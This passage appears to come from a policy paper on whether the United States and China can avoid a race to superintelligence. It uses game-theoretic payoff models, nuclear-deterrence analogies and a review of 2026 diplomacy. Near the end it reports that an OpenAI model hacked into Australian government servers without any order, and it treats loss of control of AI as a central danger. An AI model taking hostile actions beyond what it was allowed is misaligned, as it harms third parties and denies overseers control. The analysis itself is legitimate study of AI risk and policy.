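Tan similarly says that Abraham and colleagues model the situation before a race begins, while he models a race already under way. But a government can slow down after a race has started, so whether it can still influence its rival matters more than whether the race has begun. *Against racing to AGI* argues that it can, because no country is certain to race and because one country's racing may convince the other that it has to race too. The paper takes no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

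### When restraint reduces the risk

Even if the rival races, the loss cancels completely only if holding back does not reduce the risk. This is true in the example because one racing country is as dangerous as two. Abraham and colleagues make the same assumption and acknowledge that changing it could change the result.

Suppose instead that each country's project has an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then 20 percent if one country races and 36 percent if both do. A country facing a racing rival can expect −30 if it holds back and −36 if it races, so restraint is now the better choice whatever the rival does. But if each project's risk were 5 percent, racing would still be better, at about −10 against −15. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on an online forum, makes a similar point in the discussion below it, that restraint would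 be the best choice across a wider range of risks if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds cases in which a country should pause even if its rival does not. In its model, a racing country that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a pausing country has none. The result depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much winning matters, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely.

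If two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe win when both pause. A country that raced alone would raise that chance to just under 70 percent, but would also create a 12 percent risk of catastrophe. The formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Pausing while the rival races makes sense only if a catastrophe would be at least about 8.9 times as bad as winning would be good.

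That second result depends on the model's odd assumption that a pausing country can still win. Against an equal rival that races, the pausing country has an 18 percent chance of developing superintelligence first, and would do so safely, so the total risk of catastrophe falls from 15 to about 12 percent. A real moratorium would give a country no chance of winning and would not make a racing rival any safer. The model better describes slow, careful development than a moratorium, and it assumes that enough care removes all the danger.

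The model also shows how a lead might matter. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice. The laggard could then raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader paused. If a catastrophe would be about 1.4 to 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good, the leader does best to pause and the laggard does best to race. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion".

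### Costs that only the racing country pays

Tan's cancellation also fails if part of the loss falls only on the country that deploys the AI. He proposes that a regulator require developers to deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy an AI without an independent safety certificate. To make a developer weigh the full damage to both countries, the deposit would have to be 2D, twice the loss each country would suffer in a catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could deposit that much, although a smaller sum would still have some effect. A larger obstacle is that no regulator has authority over both the United States and China.

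He also suggests sharing the prize. With I at 1, D at 100 and an even chance of keeping control, the winner would have to give up about 49.5 percent of it. But if winning brought complete dominance, nobody could make the winner keep a promise to share.

Katzke and Futerman describe a harm that a racing country might suffer alone. Whoever controlled a superintelligence would have overwhelming power at home as well as abroad, so an American victory could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. The rival would not suffer this loss in the same way, so the loss would not cancel out in a comparison of the two sides. But the leaders who decide whether to race might be the people who gained that power, and they might not count the end of democracy as a loss.

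### Disputed estimates of the risk

In the model in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, mutual restraint is stable when the risk of catastrophe exceeds W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. The same formula gives the chance of retaliation needed to deter a nuclear attack. The risk must be above 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and above 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing the race does not affect this threshold, because it matters only if the rival races.

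Nobody knows whether the actual risk is that high. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. In data from more than 2,700 of them, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. Median estimates of the chance of extinction alone are often about 5 percent. These figures are only loosely relevant to the models because they concern the total danger from AI, while a government deciding whether to race needs to know how much danger racing would add. The surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite don't estimate that.

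The leaders of AI companies also take the danger seriously. According to the forum post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". They have kept building anyway, perhaps because they think winning is worth the risk or that their rivals will race regardless.

Countries may also believe that they would be more careful than their rivals. Tan calls the effect of this belief the "saviour premium", and it turns fear of a catastrophe into a reason to hurry. Suppose that a country thinks it has a 60 percent chance of keeping AI under control and its rival only 50 percent. If the loss from a catastrophe, D, is 100, deploying before its rival would reduce the country's expected loss from 50 to 40. It would then want to deploy first at a cost of 1, even if the AI had no other value. Both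 countries can believe this about each other, though at most one can be right.

Tan also doubts that a limited AI disaster would lead to cooperation. Such a disaster might persuade governments that a larger one would be worse than they had thought, but in his model this would not slow them down, and a government that trusted its own engineers more than its rival's would speed up. This conclusion again assumes that the rival cannot be deterred. In the two-by-two example, an accident that raised both governments' estimates of the risk from 5 to 20 percent would make mutual restraint stable.

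Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. If one government thinks the risk is 20 percent and the other thinks it is 5 percent, the second will race. The first will then race too if it knows this and its restraint would not reduce the danger. A government that dismissed superintelligence altogether, as Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to do at first, would have no reason to race for it. It would be less dangerous than a government that believed in the rewards but dismissed the risks.

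### How much trust is enough?

Restraint can fail even when both governments take the risk seriously, because each has to judge whether the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government on the verge of building a superintelligence. It estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of the AI if it goes ahead, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it stops. Because it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, it builds the AI.

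In the two-by-two example, the size of the risk matters when a country is unsure what its rival will do. The country should hold back if the probability that its rival will do the same is greater than 0.1 / r, where r is the risk of catastrophe. It needs to be more than about 91 percent sure that its rival will hold back if the risk is 11 percent, more than 50 percent sure if the risk is 20 percent, and more than 20 percent sure if the risk is 50 percent.

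Katzke and Futerman use this relationship to argue that verification, the checks on whether each side is keeping an agreement, would not have to be perfect. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back against a racing rival 0. With those numbers, even a 12 percent chance that the rival would hold back is enough to make restraint the better choice. But they chose payoffs that make restraint very attractive. A government that thought the danger only slightly outweighed the advantage of racing would want to be nearly certain that its rival would hold back.

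Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections good enough to catch cheating can also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on this argument but expect the problem to be smaller for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres and would look different from ordinary civilian AI. This is optimistic, since a company can train a commercial model in the same buildings and by much the same methods. Katzke and Futerman concede that an agreement would be harder to check if training were spread across many sites or needed fewer chips.

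Verification may also help less as the race nears its end. In Tan's account, a country that sees that its rival is years from deployment has time to work on safety, but a country that is behind and sees that its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe AI of its own. Abraham and colleagues reach a related result in a version of their model with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Suppose that racing alone would bring a net gain of 20 if AGI arrived in the current round, while careful development would yield 5 more if it did not. Restraint is then stable only while the chance of AGI in each round is below 20 percent. It may not be stable even then, because racing could also bring larger profits along the way.

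### Why an accident is not a punishment

The shared danger of an AI accident can make two countries hold back, as mutual vulnerability does, but a government cannot threaten its rival with the accident or promise to spare the rival in return for restraint. After a nuclear attack, the victim decides whether to retaliate, and a state that does not attack has much less reason to fear retaliation. An AI accident would happen without anyone choosing it, and it would harm a careful country as much as a reckless one.

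A country can also threaten to race if its rival does, but this is a weak punishment. In the two-by-two example, a country that races in reply takes away the 10 points its rival would have gained, but the rival's expected loss from a catastrophe stays the same. Abraham and colleagues consider a strategy in which both countries hold back until one breaks the agreement, and then both race permanently. That might deter cheating over many years, but the punishment would come too late if the cheating produced AGI at once.

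The threat to race in reply is stronger if a second project adds to the danger. If each project had an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the second would raise the total risk from 20 to 36 percent. This would resemble Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. But carrying out the threat would also lower the threatening country's own expected payoff from −30 to −36, so its rival might not believe it.

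Progress in AI safety can also undermine this kind of restraint. If two countries are holding back because the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, and researchers reduce it to 5 percent, each country now does better by racing whatever the other does. Both then race, and each one's expected payoff falls from 0 to −5. Better missile defences can weaken nuclear deterrence in a similar way. A nuclear state can respond by building more missiles, but no sensible government would make AI more dangerous to deter its rival from racing.

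## What the United States and China say and do

A shared danger can restrain the United States and China only if their leaders believe in it. Those beliefs are private, but the two countries have a six-decade record as nuclear rivals and have recently begun official talks about AI.

### Acknowledging vulnerability and accepting it

Chinese officials have long asked the United States to recognise that the two countries are mutually vulnerable, but American officials have never formally done so. Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official, explains their reluctance in *US-China Mutual Vulnerability*, a 2022 collection of essays from Pacific Forum, by distinguishing between acknowledging vulnerability and accepting it. A government acknowledges vulnerability by admitting what the other side's missiles could do, but accepting it also means being content for the other side to feel sure it can retaliate,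 and avoiding weapons that would undermine that confidence.

By this standard, Roberts writes, the United States accepted vulnerability to the Soviet Union when it signed the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. It has avoided deciding whether to accept vulnerability to China. Administrations from Clinton's to Trump's first told Chinese officials that American missile defences were not meant to stop a large Chinese attack. This did little to reassure China, which expected to retaliate with the few missiles it had left after an American first strike. American participants in unofficial meetings have generally said that the United States tacitly accepts vulnerability but will not commit itself politically.

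Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said at a conference in Omaha on 5 August 2026 that because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". Liang (2026) judges in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* that Colby came close to the recognition China wants.

Colby had set out his reasoning in a speech that May, published as *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* (Colby 2026). Like Waltz and Jervis, he thinks survivable arsenals make unlimited war between major powers almost inherently irrational. He considers "escalation dominance", the ability to prevail at every level of violence, unattainable at a credible cost, and he acknowledges that an opponent fighting close to home may care more about the outcome. But he concludes that the United States needs better ways to fight a limited war.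 In August he said these should include limited nuclear options, and the review of nuclear strategy he is leading will recommend more of them. Colby therefore accepts the premise of the theory of the nuclear revolution but expects military competition to continue, which puts him much closer to the stability-instability paradox.

American policy on damage limitation is less clear. NBC News reported in August that the review would give it less emphasis, but *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Arms Control Association, 2026) points out that this need not mean abandoning it. *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that China's arsenal is growing and that the United States will soon have too few strategic weapons to meet the traditional requirement. If this shortage is the main reason for the change, American officials are giving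 up a mission they can no longer perform, and might take it up again if AI made it feasible.

Congress, however, has paid to reopen missile tubes on American submarines and told the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on its land-based missiles. The administration is still developing Golden Dome. A Chinese planner who looked at American programmes and ignored the speeches would have little reason to think that the United States had accepted mutual vulnerability.

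### Should the United States say so?

The simplest argument for acknowledging mutual vulnerability is that it exists. Perkovich (2022), in *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability*, expects both governments to have the resources to keep each other's society vulnerable for the foreseeable future. Roberts agrees that vulnerability is inescapable and thinks the United States should accept it. He expects the main benefit to be a clearer American strategy, and doubts that acceptance would persuade Chinese leaders to slow their build-up, because they have firm ideas about American intentions and put little trust in American reassurances.

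The main worry about such a statement is its effect on allies. Japanese experts have feared that China would take it as a sign that the United States expected to back down in a crisis. One of them, Sugio Takahashi, notes that in the decade after the 1972 treaty, the Soviet Union built up its nuclear forces and invaded Afghanistan. That sequence does not show that the treaty emboldened Soviet leaders, and Roberts replies that China is likely to become more assertive whatever the United States says. An article in War on the Rocks warns instead that leaving the problem unmentioned could fatally weaken the credibility of American commitments in Asia.

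Matthew Costlow, another contributor to the Pacific Forum collection, objects that nobody has defined "vulnerable". It is unclear whether China would be satisfied if ten of its warheads could reach American cities or would want a hundred, and whether they would have to get through after an American first strike. American officials would have an incentive to say that the loss of one city was enough, because any larger Chinese force would then look excessive. Chinese officials would have an incentive to set the threshold higher. They have also made an American declaration of mutual vulnerability a condition of talks, but American officials would need talks to learn what they were declaring.

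This is a good argument against signing a vague statement. It matters less for deterrence, because an American president can fear losing one city without agreeing with China on how many cities would count.

The Cold War record also suggests that a declaration would reveal little. In the same collection, Heather Williams describes how Ronald Reagan told the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985 that their countries were locked into mutual assured destruction, then almost immediately called the arrangement uncivilised. Their joint statement that year renounced military superiority. Reagan believed that the United States was vulnerable, but he kept funding research into a missile shield meant to end that vulnerability by making nuclear weapons obsolete.

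### How Chinese officials see it

China's position has been more consistent than that of the United States. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), China has spent decades building a second-strike force to secure mutual vulnerability with the United States, and many Chinese nuclear experts think this vulnerability makes both arms races and nuclear use less likely.

In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper that repeats China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first and accuses "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority". The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* identifies this country as the United States. The white paper also lists missile defence and military AI among the developments upsetting the balance between offence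 and defence. China's stated priorities for its nuclear forces include survivability, early warning and the ability to penetrate defences. A government would want these if it doubted that enough of its missiles would get through.

Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, traces this doubt to China's history as the weaker party. The United States threatened China with nuclear weapons during the Korean War and two crises over Taiwan, and the Soviet Union did so in 1969. Chinese officials then saw the nuclear powers propose limits on testing once those powers had done enough tests themselves. By the time China signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, it had conducted 45 tests and the United States 1,050. Chinese officials learned to see arms control as a way for stronger states to hold China back, so they prioritized building up their forces over reassuring others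 and kept those forces secret.

Wu thinks Chinese strategists are unlikely to see reducing nuclear risks as a shared interest until they believe their forces could survive a first strike. He wants the United States to accept mutual vulnerability and limit its strategic weapons and defences, and he wants China to pay more attention to reassurance. His account fits China's refusal to discuss limits while its arsenal more than doubled in a decade. But a government that wanted a large arsenal for coercion would also expand it before negotiating, and secrecy makes it hard to tell whether China is seeking survivable forces or a means of coercion.

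Roberts reports that Chinese officials also worry about American conventional weapons, particularly fast, long-range missiles. If such missiles destroyed China's nuclear forces but killed few people, a Chinese threat to destroy American cities in return might not be believable. More warheads would not entirely solve this problem, because it concerns China's willingness to retaliate as well as its ability.

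Chinese leaders therefore behave as if China were vulnerable and they were unsure whether the United States was. American leaders behave as if both countries were vulnerable, but keep looking for ways to reduce the damage a nuclear war would do to their own. Both governments are more cautious about going to war than about buying weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union were during the Cold War.

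### Three explanations of AI policy

The two governments' conduct might similarly show what they believe about AI. If their leaders thought that a superintelligence could escape everyone's control, they would probably discuss that danger and propose limits to each other. If each side mainly feared the other's success, it would probably turn to warnings, red lines or sabotage, as in the MAIM proposal. If the leaders took neither danger seriously, they would race to build more powerful AI.

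In the best-known sign of shared concern, President Biden and Xi Jinping, China's leader, affirmed in November 2024 "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covered one use of AI and placed no limit on how capable AI could become. Both governments gave up little by making it, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision.

AI became a larger part of US-China relations in 2026. Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, where he and Xi Jinping promoted a relationship of what Fudan University (2026) calls "strategic stability". The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, but Xi used it more broadly. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's emphasis on it as an attempt to prolong a truce in the trade war and gain time.

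Xi visited the White House on 24 September. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the two governments' accounts of what they agreed. According to the American account, they will hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and set up a channel to communicate about incidents. The Chinese account mentions continued dialogue on AI, joint efforts to prevent its misuse, and a principle that AI "must be kept under human control".

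That principle is the closest the two governments have come to naming loss of control as a common problem. However, the agreement has no enforcement or verification, and Lonergan points out that it would not restrain either country's AI development. She groups it with Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. The next exchange was due by the end of November and had not taken place when she wrote on 6 November.

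The evidence that the two countries are racing is plainer. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Even the talks became part of the contest when Chinese state media and commentators said that the Trump administration wanted them because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026).

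It is much less certain that China is racing towards superintelligence in particular. The five-year plan's language is consistent with wanting superintelligence, but also with wanting better factories and weapons. In July China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, which looks more like a bid for markets and influence. Lonergan notes that Chinese leaders also regard AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's security, which would give them a reason to distrust a system that nobody could control. China could still have a secret project, but American officials who justify haste by pointing to a Chinese race for superintelligence are inferring that race from China's general ambition.

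There is little public sign of the behaviour MAIM predicts. The September meeting produced no announced red line and no threat against either country's AI projects. American restrictions on technology exports slow a rival down, but governments also use them in ordinary economic competition. Sabotage would probably be secret, so its absence from the public record is weaker evidence against MAIM.

### What racing reveals about belief

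Open racing doesn't show that the two governments take the shared danger lightly if, as in the earlier two-by-two example, racing is the best reply to a rival that races. In that case, a frightened government would race just as a complacent one would.

Friendly statements are weak evidence of what a government believes, because it can make them without meaning them. Suppose a government worried about losing control of AI would sign a non-binding statement 95 percent of the time, and an unworried one 70 percent of the time. An observer who began with even odds that a government is worried should raise that probability only to 58 percent after it signs. Opening data centres to foreign inspectors would be much stronger evidence. If 20 percent of worried governments and only 1 percent of unworried ones would do so, the same observer should become about 95 percent sure that a government is worried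 if it opens them. If it does not, the probability should fall only to about 45 percent, because most worried governments would also refuse.

These percentages are invented, but the real record has the same weakness. It contains statements that required little sacrifice and no concessions that required much. It can therefore support a judgement that fear of AI has not yet restrained either government very much, but not an estimate of how much fear there is. A government may not have a single belief in any case, since the officials who arrange a dialogue on superintelligence may not be the ones who decide how fast to build it.

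### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The intelligence was false, but American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. CNN disclosed the episode on 18 September, six days before Xi's visit, and Biddle (2026) recounts it in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*.

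Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required American forces to attack the ship, China to respond with force, and both governments to keep escalating. Nuclear-armed states have stopped well short of such escalation after far worse incidents, including India's accidental firing of a missile into Pakistan in 2022. Intelligence services made serious mistakes long before they had language models, and one case cannot show that AI makes such mistakes more common.

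The incident is still good evidence of how inadvertent escalation could begin. The mistake arose at the intelligence stage, many decisions before anyone would have considered nuclear weapons, so the 2024 promise of human control over nuclear use did not cover it. People were in control throughout, and they prepared to act because they believed the report. Chinese leaders would have known nothing about the software and would have taken an American attack on a Chinese ship as deliberate.

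The new channel for AI incidents might not have helped, because American officers could not have warned China about an error they had not noticed. It could be more useful when an AI system acts without orders. During Xi's visit, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert argues that the hack raised the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts without any political decision. If the servers had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe an American assurance that nobody had ordered the attack.
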